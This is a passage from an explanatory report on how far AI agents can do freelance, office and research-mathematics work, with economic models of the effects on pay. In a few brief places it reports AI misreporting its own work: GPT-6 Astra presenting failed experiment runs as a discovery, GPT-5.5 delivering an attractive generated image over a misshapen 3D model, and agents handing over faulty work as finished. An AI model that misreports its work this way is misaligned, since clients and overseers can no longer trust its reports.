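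| Manus | October 2025 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.80% | 38 |

Most of these scores are so low that a few lucky projects could change the ranking. Fable 5's lead is harder to attribute to luck, because it completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Import AI (2026) and other early reports gave its score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, judges had assessed only 218 of its 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. Newer models do not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, lower than several older systems.

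Some of the improvement may come from changes in the test conditions. In 2025, agents usually had an hour per project and could spend at most $30, and their deliverables cost $2.34 on average. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, suspect that these conditions made the early models look worse than they were. But they also report that Opus 4.5 completed only about 4% of projects even with much more time and software. The critic and the larger budgets could explain part of the rise after that, but they don't explain why Fable 5 did so much better than Opus 4.8, because both had a critic and the Center for AI Safety set the budgets so that most projects would finish before the money ran out.

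Scale Labs' leaderboard had 15 entries in late July 2026, with Fable 5 at the top. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since then, but none appears to have a published score. The best score was rising quickly, so 15.8% is probably out of date.

### What agents could and could not finish

In the first round, the agents' few successes were mostly in creative work. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voiceovers to opening and closing music. They also produced acceptable logos and advertisements, wrote reports, collected data from websites and coded simple interactive charts. Manus, for example, completed a brief for two Halloween-themed Facebook advertisements that had to combine recipe pictures with a slogan and a discount code.

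The Halloween advertisements are very close to the kind of commission that AI would take first according to the 2022 argument. But agents also completed programming jobs at this stage and failed at a lot of visual work, so the difference between art and code doesn't fully explain the first successes.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 assessments into four kinds of fault, and a deliverable could have more than one. The quality was poor in 45.6% of deliverables, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 14.8% had parts that did not match each other. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew childish pictures out of simple shapes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

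A client can reject an eight-second video almost immediately, so it wastes little time. The judges needed only 11.4 minutes per assessment on average, but Mazeika and colleagues expected this to rise as the work improved. Someone has to look closely at Fable 5's ring, for example, to see why it isn't good enough. The figures for each kind of fault come from 2025, and newer agents with a critic probably deliver fewer empty files and truncated videos.

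### Longer jobs were not harder

METR measures AI progress in programming by the length of the tasks a model can complete, which works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. But in freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took professionals longer.

One reason is that people and AI are slow at different tasks. A skilled musician can write down a tune fairly quickly, and almost anyone can play a new game to look for faults, but agents could do neither reliably. Yet in minutes they could finish some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours. The early successes were not especially small jobs either. Manus's six successful projects were worth $1,720 in total, an average of about $287, compared with $200 for the median project.

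Longer jobs could still be harder within each type of work. Suppose agents complete 40% of ten-hour illustration jobs and 30% of forty-hour ones, but only 4% and 2% of 3D modelling jobs of the same lengths. If a quarter of the ten-hour jobs are illustration and the rest are 3D modelling, agents complete 13% of them. If 40% of the forty-hour jobs are illustration and the rest are 3D modelling, agents complete about 13% of those too. Length then seems to make no difference overall, even though agents complete fewer of the longer jobs in both types of work.

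The test is too small to rule this out. Its 240 projects cover 23 types of work, or about ten projects each, and only 84% of them have working times, which the freelancers estimated themselves. Either way, a client can predict whether an agent can do a project much better from the type of work than from the number of hours it takes.

Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for freelancers fell most for jobs of one to three weeks. If AI is not generally better at short jobs, demand for these may have fallen most because a larger share of them involved only text.

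### An AI judge that accepted too much

Paying people to judge every deliverable is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate the judging. The researchers built an agent that opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. They adjusted the agent's strictness using work by four earlier models until it accepted about 3%, close to the human judges' 3.3%. Then they had it judge work by two models that had not been used in the adjustment.

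The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. Of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, the judge accepted about 43 and people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the projects the judge accepted were ones that people had rejected. If a client had relied on the judge, about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects they accepted would therefore have been unacceptable.

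An AI judge can miss serious flaws in a project. In one example, an apartment owner wanted a floor plan, some furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had used an image generator to make it, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look at it from several angles. Agents are still bad at operating such programs, so they have as much trouble checking the work as doing it. People find checking much easier than doing the work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, while a human judge needed only minutes to assess the AI's version.

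The critic may have made the problem worse. An agent that keeps revising until an AI critic finds no more faults will fix mainly the faults an AI can detect, leaving those that another AI is also likely to miss. The Center for AI Safety did not test this explanation, but it would account for why the automated judge's ratings matched people's on earlier models and were then too high for the new ones.

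The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (the correlation between the rankings was 0.90). A developer can therefore use it to find out which of two models is better, but a client can't rely on it to decide whether to accept a particular floor plan. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with *GDPval*, its test of professional tasks, where the automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

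### How the test differs from hiring someone

Real clients and designers talk to each other, and a book cover may go through dozens of versions. Mazeika and colleagues excluded types of work that depend on talking to the client, and they gave the agents only one chance to satisfy the human judges. This could make the scores too low, because an agent might easily fix a fault if the client could write back that the prongs looked clumsy or that a file was missing.

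However, the lack of conversation also made the jobs easier. The freelancers who supplied the briefs had already finished the work, so they knew what the client had wanted in the end. Mazeika and colleagues then made sure that each brief and its files contained everything necessary. An ordinary client would give an agent a much vaguer description. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The comparison also favored the professionals. They had completed 89 jobs on average, they offered their own samples, and the researchers kept only projects that the professional had completed successfully. The human success rate is 100% by design, although real freelancers sometimes deliver late, misread a brief or disappear. The judges knew which version was the professional's and had learned about common faults in AI work, which could have made them stricter. Brand and Burnham point out that agents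 in 2025 also had to use less capable substitutes for Photoshop and Fusion 360, which do not run on Linux.

Perhaps the largest difference is that the judges did not consider whether a client might accept worse work for a few dollars. They compared the AI's work with a professional's version that a real client would never have seen. A small restaurant that would be happy with a $200 animation might also be happy with a clumsier one for $10, and without the $10 option it might have had no animation at all.

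Some evidence suggests that clients on Upwork have begun to care more about price. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang that covers almost 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the types of work most exposed to language models, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired. Hourly rates became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. This suggests that many clients are not looking for the best deliverable they can get, though it doesn't prove that they accepted worse work, because AI may have helped cheap freelancers match the quality of expensive ones.

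### Why freelance work declined while agents failed most projects

Freelance job posts for writing had already fallen by 30% in 2023, yet the best AI agent of October 2025 could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. These results differ mainly because the index excludes most writing. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs, so researchers would have learned little about progress by including them. The index therefore measures AI mainly on work that was still difficult for it.

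Suppose 30 of every 100 freelance jobs are writing, and AI can do half of those but only 2.5% of the other 70. Clients could then order about 17 of the 100 jobs from AI, although a test that left out writing would show an automation rate of 2.5%.

AI can also take a lot of work of one type while its average score is very low, because clients give it the jobs it does well and hire freelancers for the rest. Suppose a client instead tried a 2025 agent first on every $200 project and hired a freelancer only if it failed. At a 2.5% success rate, this would save an average of $5 per project in freelancer fees. But generating the work would cost $2.34, and 11.4 minutes of checking would cost another $9.50 if the client's time is worth $50 an hour, so the client would lose about $7 per project. With Fable 5's success rate, the average saving in fees rises to $31.60, and trying the agent first saves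 money if the AI costs less than about $22 per project. A client who only needs a logo, and knows that AI can usually make one, can save almost the whole $200.

An agent can also reduce demand for freelancers without finishing a project. Hasan's interviewees described clients who had built most of a program with AI before hiring a developer. The Remote Labor Index counts such an attempt as a failure, but the developer is paid for a much smaller job.

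### Higher scores on office tasks

AI models did far better on *GDPval*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes it as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field compares the model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. One task is to prepare a quotation for a customer who wants medical equipment, and another is to reply by email to an enquiry about a savings plan.

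In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professionals on 47.6% of a sample of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74%, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. Scores for the newest models are missing here too, and OpenAI did not report one for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

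The regular version of GPT-5.2 was tested on both *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index, with different settings. It matched or beat professionals on 71% of *GDPval*'s tasks and completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The freelance projects take people about four times as long as the *GDPval* tasks, but length probably doesn't explain the gap, since longer freelance projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones. The type of deliverable probably matters more. Most *GDPval* tasks involve research and writing, which language models do well. One of the freelance projects required a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of their features. The professional spent 60 hours on it, presumably much of that on small visual details.

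Neither test shows how well AI would do someone's whole job, because every task comes with complete instructions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI some of their own organisation's regular work and assessed it by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been unacceptable. Although Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, it designed a chart too cluttered to read easily. GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment badly, so that 22% of its runs produced no answer, and then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November, including these two stronger ones, met its standard for employees.

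Yet Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. When a test leaves out such tasks, as the Remote Labor Index leaves out content writing, AI can keep failing most of the test even as people hand over more of their work to it.

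## Research mathematics: expert work ordered with a prompt

By late 2026, AI could turn a short written request into a finished proof, though few kinds of work are less routine than proving new theorems. Understanding an open problem can take years of study, and often only a few specialists can judge a solution. If AI always automated common, modestly paid work first, research mathematics should have been one of the last fields it reached.

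djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes how quickly this happened. In the middle of 2025, the headline news was that AI had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the few months before December 2026, dozens of open problems fell. AI systems found some of the solutions alone, and mathematicians found others with heavy help from AI. In November, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed.

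### One prompt for each problem

The largest batch of results came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). The person writing the prompt supplied a mathematical question and received a paper that answered it, without needing to know how to find the answer.

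According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000. People had spent far longer on some of the same problems. Willison reproduces a comment by Jake Boggan, who had worked on one of them, Barnette's conjecture in graph theory, for thousands of hours over 24 years.

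Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases of a problem. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems OpenAI had tried.

Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%, and most of the others are general proofs. This suggests that the model did not mostly do an easier kind of work, such as finding a single counterexample to a general claim.

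OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so it is harder to tell how much the company helped the model by choosing suitable problems or putting hints in the prompts. A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians write proofs for one another and leave out steps that an expert can fill in, so a mistake can stay hidden in a gap for years. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs without such gaps. Every step must follow, by fixed rules, from an axiom, a definition or something already proved.

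A simple example is the proof that two even numbers always add up to an even number. A number is even if it is twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. To check this proof, the computer looks up the definition of "even", then confirms that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n) by the rules of arithmetic and that the result has the form the definition requires. If the proof had 2mn in place of 2(m + n), the check would fail.

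A research proof can have very many steps, but a computer checks each one in the same way, however strange the idea behind it. Finding the proof may require trying hundreds of ideas that fail, while checking it requires only one pass through the finished text. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean, so that a computer can check it, used to take specialists a long time. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, AI can now "autoformalize" proofs, meaning that it does the translation too.

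A person still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The computer accepts it as a well-formed statement, and somebody will notice the mistake only by reading it carefully or trying to prove it.

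Some statements are much harder to read than others. One of OpenAI's results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, takes nine lines to state in Lean and uses a definition from a library that experts have checked. The company Axiom Math has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. A garbled statement is often false, like the careless version of Fermat's theorem, and a false statement can't be proved.

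About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code, but the code does not always cover the main result. Xena puts the number of theorems with code at 290 and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. In one of these papers, on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code covers only a corollary.

### What a 9% success rate costs

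OpenAI's model produced a result for 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%, a lower rate than the 15.8% of freelance projects that Fable 5 completed. A failed proof does little harm if a computer can reject it, whereas a freelancer who failed ten commissions out of eleven would soon have no clients, because each failure would waste a client's time and might make them miss a deadline.

Suppose each attempt costs g to generate and v to check, and a share p of attempts succeed. The average cost of one good result is then

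(g + v) / p

If each attempt costs $500, checking is free and 9.3% of attempts succeed, a successful result costs about $5,400 on average. If an expert spends 80 hours checking each attempt at $100 an hour, that rises to about $91,000, because the client also pays for checking the failures. With Lean, an expert can wait until a proof has passed and then read only the statement. Two hours of reading would add $200 to the $5,400.

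The client can therefore tolerate many more failures. If a result is worth $50,000, trying the model makes sense when p is higher than (g + v)/50,000. That threshold is 1% when checking is free and 17% when the expert checks the result, so a model that succeeds 9.3% of the time is worth trying in the first case but not in the second.

Expert checking also lets some mistakes through. Suppose all 3,628 failed attempts had produced plausible but wrong proofs, and reviewers had missed 5% of them. They would have accepted about 181 wrong proofs along with the 372 good results, so about a third of the accepted work would have been wrong. In practice, some attempts may end in a reported failure instead of a wrong proof, which would leave fewer errors for reviewers to miss. A complete Lean proof of the right statement avoids the problem.

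These sums assume that failed attempts use as much computing as successful ones, and companies' cost figures often leave the failures out. In August, OpenAI published ten results from a version of its Astra model. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's figure of roughly $2,000 for the computing needed to find the solutions. The wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison read it as the cost of each, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If each attempt cost $2,000 and the success rate was the same as in October, each result cost about $21,500 with failures included.

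Easy checking also lets people without a mathematical reputation order proofs. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, and anyone can assign one to their own AI agent. An answer counts only if it passes a proof checker, and the site records failed attempts. Only 1,939 of the problems, about 3%, are already written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. For the others, someone first has to translate the problem into a form that a computer can check.

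### Papers without a computer-checked proof

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. Leech and colleagues report that 14 more papers needed repairs within days, which they consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawals make up less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but hardly anyone had read the rest by then.

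More errors could spread in the same way, because some papers in the release build on others. For example, the 62-page solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers depends on two other new results from OpenAI's model. The solution shows that no general method can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions.

OpenAI had already encountered this difficulty in February, when it attempted ten research problems set by mathematicians. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". The mathematician Henry Wilton looked at a dozen or so results he cared about in the October release, and wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he expected checking and digesting them to take months.

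A client who commissions a book cover also checks the finished work. OpenAI paid for the computing but left much of the checking to mathematicians who had not ordered the work. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) makes the same complaint. OpenAI has promised more Lean proofs and money for workshops on the major results, which would help with part of the checking.

### What the experts still did

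Thomas Bloom's website collects problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who sometimes stated them ambiguously and can no longer be asked what he meant. Quanta Magazine describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, a task similar to writing a brief for a client. Stating the problem well matters more when a machine does the work, because a machine can spend hours correctly proving a version that nobody cares about.

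AI has begun to help judge which problems are important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs, and says the ranking is not an expert consensus. OpenAI's release included proofs for 90 of these 500 problems. The models' judgements of importance probably depend heavily on what mathematicians have written about the problems, so they may be less reliable for a new question nobody has discussed.

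A proof can also be correct without giving proper credit to earlier work. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer was impressed, but in August several experts had accused OpenAI of misconduct over an earlier release, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. It has since promised better citations in future releases.

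Explaining the results may take the most work. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a known method does. OpenAI's model proved it, and the proof was checked in Lean. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz said the paper containing the proof was so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She said its citations were often irrelevant and called its central construction "some alien craziness". She asked another OpenAI model, Astra, for a clear version of two key claims, and it assembled them from passages throughout the paper.

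If the client only wants to know whether the conjecture is true, the Lean proof is enough. Mathematicians usually want to know why it is true, so that they can use the idea elsewhere. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". By that standard, OpenAI's model delivered only part of the work.

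### Mathematicians on how their work has changed

Some mathematicians felt that AI had taken the part of the job they liked best. Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts that solving problems no longer seemed to distinguish a mathematician, which was sad for people who enjoy it. Williams added that someone still has to think about what the good conjectures should be. Xiaolei Wu checked the list and found that it included almost all the major open problems in group theory, Wu's own field. Wu had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT and had expected this to happen perhaps a year later.

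Others describe AI as a tool for their own research. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI to translate his papers into Lean, which verifies the results and helps him improve them. He also published instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. Moshkovitz also thought mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. Much of the recent progress has come from this kind of collaboration. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label to its list of open problems because people who directed AI step by step had solved several that they probably could not have solved without it.

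Even specialists in computer-checked proof, whose skills should be in demand, have mixed feelings about AI. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about it but fear that rushing to put everything into Lean would do lasting damage.

Universities rarely pay mathematicians by the theorem, so mathematicians did not lose commissions to OpenAI's release as artists did to image generators. But the release solved open problems that they had relied on to measure progress and plan their research. Wilton objected that OpenAI had given them no time to prepare. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson, a computer scientist, considers that position untenable. He argues that open problems are there for anyone to solve, that reserving them for mathematicians would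 protect careers without clearly benefiting the public, and that nobody could enforce this once ordinary subscribers have equally capable models.

The effect on careers could still harm the public if it leaves too few people who understand the results. Bessis recalls announcing a theorem on a conference slide, never writing up the proof, and realising that this had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. A published AI proof could have a similar effect on a whole research area. Henry Bradford worries that bright young people will no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the craft.

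Suppose AI resolves a tenth of the remaining open problems suitable for doctoral students every six months. A problem that a student picks at random then has about a 53% chance of still being open three years later. The student can use AI to solve it sooner, but everyone else can also use AI to work on it.

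## Economic models of AI as an independent worker and as an assistant

AI can prove a theorem by itself or help a mathematician prove one, and the difference may affect whose pay rises. Ide and Talamàs (2023) model this difference in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, comparing AI that works independently with AI that can only assist. Autor and Thompson model a related difference, between machines that take over the easy parts of a job and those that take over the hard parts.

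### Workers, solvers and two kinds of AI

In Ide and Talamàs's model, each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1. Every task contains a problem whose difficulty is a random number in the same range, and a person can solve it alone if their knowledge is at least as high as its difficulty. Someone with knowledge 0.25 can solve a quarter of all problems alone. Only solved problems produce output, one unit each.

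People can do better in teams. Workers take on tasks and pass the problems they can't solve to a more knowledgeable solver. Each request takes up a share h of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer either. One solver can therefore help

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers with knowledge z. If h is 0.5, a solver has time for two workers who know nothing, or for ten with knowledge 0.8, who ask much less often. Firms compete for staff until they make no profit, so solvers earn whatever their team produces minus the workers' pay.

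All AI agents in the model have the same knowledge. Independent agents can take on tasks or answer questions, as a person with that knowledge could, while assisting agents can only answer questions. Ide and Talamàs assume there is enough computing power to run more agents than people can work with. The surplus independent agents work alone, so a firm has to pay as much for an independent agent as the agent would produce alone, which is 0.425 for an agent with knowledge 0.425. Surplus assisting agents have nothing to do, so help from assisting agents is free.

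The table applies the model's formulas to the two levels of AI that Ide and Talamàs illustrate, with h set to 0.5 and people's knowledge spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Type of AI | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person | Who earns more than without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 | |
| Independent, knowledge 0.425 | 0.27 | 2.00 | Top 39% |
| Assisting, knowledge 0.425 | 0.425 | 1.56 | Bottom 77% |
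| Independent, knowledge 0.85 | 0.425 | 2.00 | Bottom 63% and top 5% |
| Assisting, knowledge 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 | Bottom 80% |

The most knowledgeable person gains from independent AI because it costs less than human workers. Without AI, this person helps about 8.5 of the best workers, who each earn 0.81, and keeps 0.19 per worker, or about 1.6 in total. Independent agents with knowledge 0.425 need help more often, so the person can supervise only about 3.5 of them. But each agent costs only 0.425, which leaves 0.575 per agent, or 2.00 in total.

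The least knowledgeable person can't solve anything alone, so their pay depends on who helps them and what the help costs. Without AI, their helper has a knowledge level of 0.76. When independent AI with a knowledge level of 0.425 arrives, the best solvers leave to supervise it, and the remaining helper has a level of only 0.53. As a result, the least knowledgeable person's pay falls from 0.36 to 0.27.

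If the AI has knowledge 0.85, it becomes the helper. Two people who know nothing can share one agent and produce 2 × 0.85 = 1.70. If the agent is independent, they pay 0.85 for it, which leaves 0.425 each. If it can only assist, its help is free and each person keeps 0.85. The least knowledgeable therefore earn twice as much when the AI can't work without them, but total output is lower because the surplus agents are idle.

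Independent AI with knowledge 0.85 harms people with knowledge between about 0.63 and 0.95, many of whom were well paid before. Someone with knowledge 0.85 earns 1.00 without AI and 0.85 with it, because a firm can rent an equally good AI agent for 0.85.

### A job without its easy parts or its hard parts

Autor and Thompson treat a job as a bundle of tasks. They assume that everyone in the job must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do, that anyone who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones, and that each job includes some tasks that need no training and that machines can't do. Automation then makes the people who do the remaining tasks more productive, but it can also remove the requirement that kept other people out of the job.

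Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours to process, six for entering details and four for settling disputed points. Of 100 people in a town, only 20 can settle disputes. All 20 process claims for $20 an hour, and together they complete 80 claims a week at $200 each.

If software enters the details for $10 a claim, the same 20 people can process 200 claims a week. If the price has to fall to $130 to attract that many claims, $120 is left after the software fee for four hours of work, and pay rises to $30 an hour.

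If the software instead settles the disputes for $10 a claim, all 100 people can do the remaining six hours of each claim. If competition then cuts pay to $12 an hour, a claim costs $82. If customers respond to price as strongly as before, they order about 530 claims a week. That is enough work for 80 people, at lower pay than the original 20 received.

Both results depend on Autor and Thompson's assumption that customers order much more when the price falls. If customers never wanted more than 80 claims a week, software that entered the details would leave work for only eight people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes the more general point that a machine's productivity alone does not determine its effect on employment and pay.

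In the first version of the example, the number of people who qualify does not fall, because anyone who could settle disputes before still can. The same is true in Autor and Thompson's formal model, where employment in such a job falls only relative to jobs that have become easier to enter. Fewer people qualify only if the remaining work becomes harder, for instance because the job gains new tasks, a possibility the formal model leaves out.

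### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

In Autor and Thompson's example, accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, and their numbers fell while their pay rose. Inventory clerks instead lost tasks that had needed training, as computers took over pricing and much of the record-keeping and left them with counting and stocking. The number of inventory clerks in the United States rose from 538,000 in 1980 to 1.48 million in 2018, while their average pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour.

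To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and identified the tasks that each of 303 occupations had lost or gained. They scored each task's expertise by its wording, counting words as expert if they are rare in general use and occur mostly in one subject. For example, dispatchers had lost the expert task of rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits, and proofreaders had lost the simple task of placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board.

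When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, compared with other occupations. Occupations whose number of tasks grew by 10% without a change in expertise had about 3% higher pay and 14% more employment.

These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the tasks economists call routine. Because this calculation uses only the job descriptions from 1977, later changes in pay can't have influenced it. Pay fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it.

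The results are a poor guide to any single occupation, since changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the variation in pay growth that the other factors leave unexplained. The wording score also produces some odd rankings, such as dental assistants above computer scientists.

The evidence is weaker for employment than for pay. In the test based on routine tasks, the predicted effect on employment is clear only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations that shrank sharply, including telephone operators. They also had to leave out typists, because all of a typist's tasks in 1977 counted as routine. The model assumes that some work always remains for people in the occupation, so it is least reliable when a machine does nearly all of a job. A client who orders a finished picture from AI is much like a caller who no longer needs an operator.

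### Predictions for assistants and agents

Ide and Talamàs's results for AI that assists workers fit the early trials in writing and customer support, where novices gained most. For AI that works independently, they cite a study by Berger and others that found postings for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT's release while postings for executives rose. ChatGPT mostly answered questions at the time, so this is indirect evidence about AI that works alone. Rising interest rates could also have had a similar effect.

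The later study of coding agents and job postings is a closer test. Senior jobs held up better than others, as the model predicts. Jobs for people with a few years of experience accounted for most of the decline, which resembles the model's losses for workers with middling knowledge when AI is independent and has knowledge 0.85. But in that case the model also predicts gains for the least knowledgeable workers, and postings for junior jobs did not rise.

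*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), based on agent configurations on GitHub, finds that better-paid occupations tend to adopt agents more, except among the most educated. Pay and adoption are linked partly because AI is more available for the work that better-paid occupations do.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* suggests that a single scale of knowledge doesn't fully explain how much developers gain from AI. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub who began using Claude Code. In the month they started, the average number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from about 0.9. Specialists who had used few languages began two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists. The gain therefore depended on how much unfamiliar work a developer could now take on, as well as on general ability. Some developers may have installed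 the agent because they had already decided to start a project in a new language, so the agent may not have caused the whole increase.

Autor and Thompson (2026) apply their own model to programmers in *Beyond Job Displacement*. AI takes over tasks that are simple for senior engineers, such as standard code and routine debugging, so senior pay should rise. For junior engineers, writing working code was the expert part of the job, so entry-level pay should fall. Entry-level employment may still increase as the field opens to people who know what they want to build but have less technical skill.

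The studies of young workers and of junior hiring have so far found that employment fell relative to less affected workers and companies. New kinds of entry-level jobs may take time to appear. But a senior engineer with an agent may also do the remaining simple tasks, and then companies would have no reason to create such jobs.

### Clients who no longer hire anyone

Neither model predicts the losses among top-rated freelancers. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people gain from independent AI because they supervise it and sell what it produces. Top-rated translators could do that too, but their clients can also order from the AI directly. These translators might instead belong to the group just below the top, which loses when AI is good enough. Inexperienced translators should then have gained, but they also lost work, though less than the top-rated ones did.

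The model has no clients who could make this choice. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are always more tasks than people and AI can do, and that every solved problem is worth the same. Under these assumptions, everyone keeps some kind of job. In an extension where computing power exceeds the number of tasks, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. This extension is closer to the market for logos, because a small company needs only one logo, however cheap they become.

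Autor and Thompson assume that people in an occupation still do the tasks a machine doesn't do. When a client orders a picture from AI, the client usually does the remaining work. Inventory clerk jobs drew more people in as the work became easier, but illustration doesn't. Pay for simple freelance logo design fell, as the model would predict for work that needs less expertise, but clients also posted fewer jobs.

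### Faulty work, better AI and future experts

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI agents always recognise a problem they can't solve and pass it on. Real agents often deliver faulty work as if it were finished. If the most knowledgeable person has to check every task, and each check takes as long as answering a question, they can supervise only two agents instead of 3.5. With AI at knowledge 0.425, they would earn 2 × 0.575 = 1.15, well below the 1.58 they earned without AI, and would do better to keep helping human workers. The most knowledgeable people's gains from AI therefore depend heavily on how quickly they can check its work. Quispe and Xu's model accounts for the effort of checking and assumes that more able developers find it easier, which gives experts another advantage.

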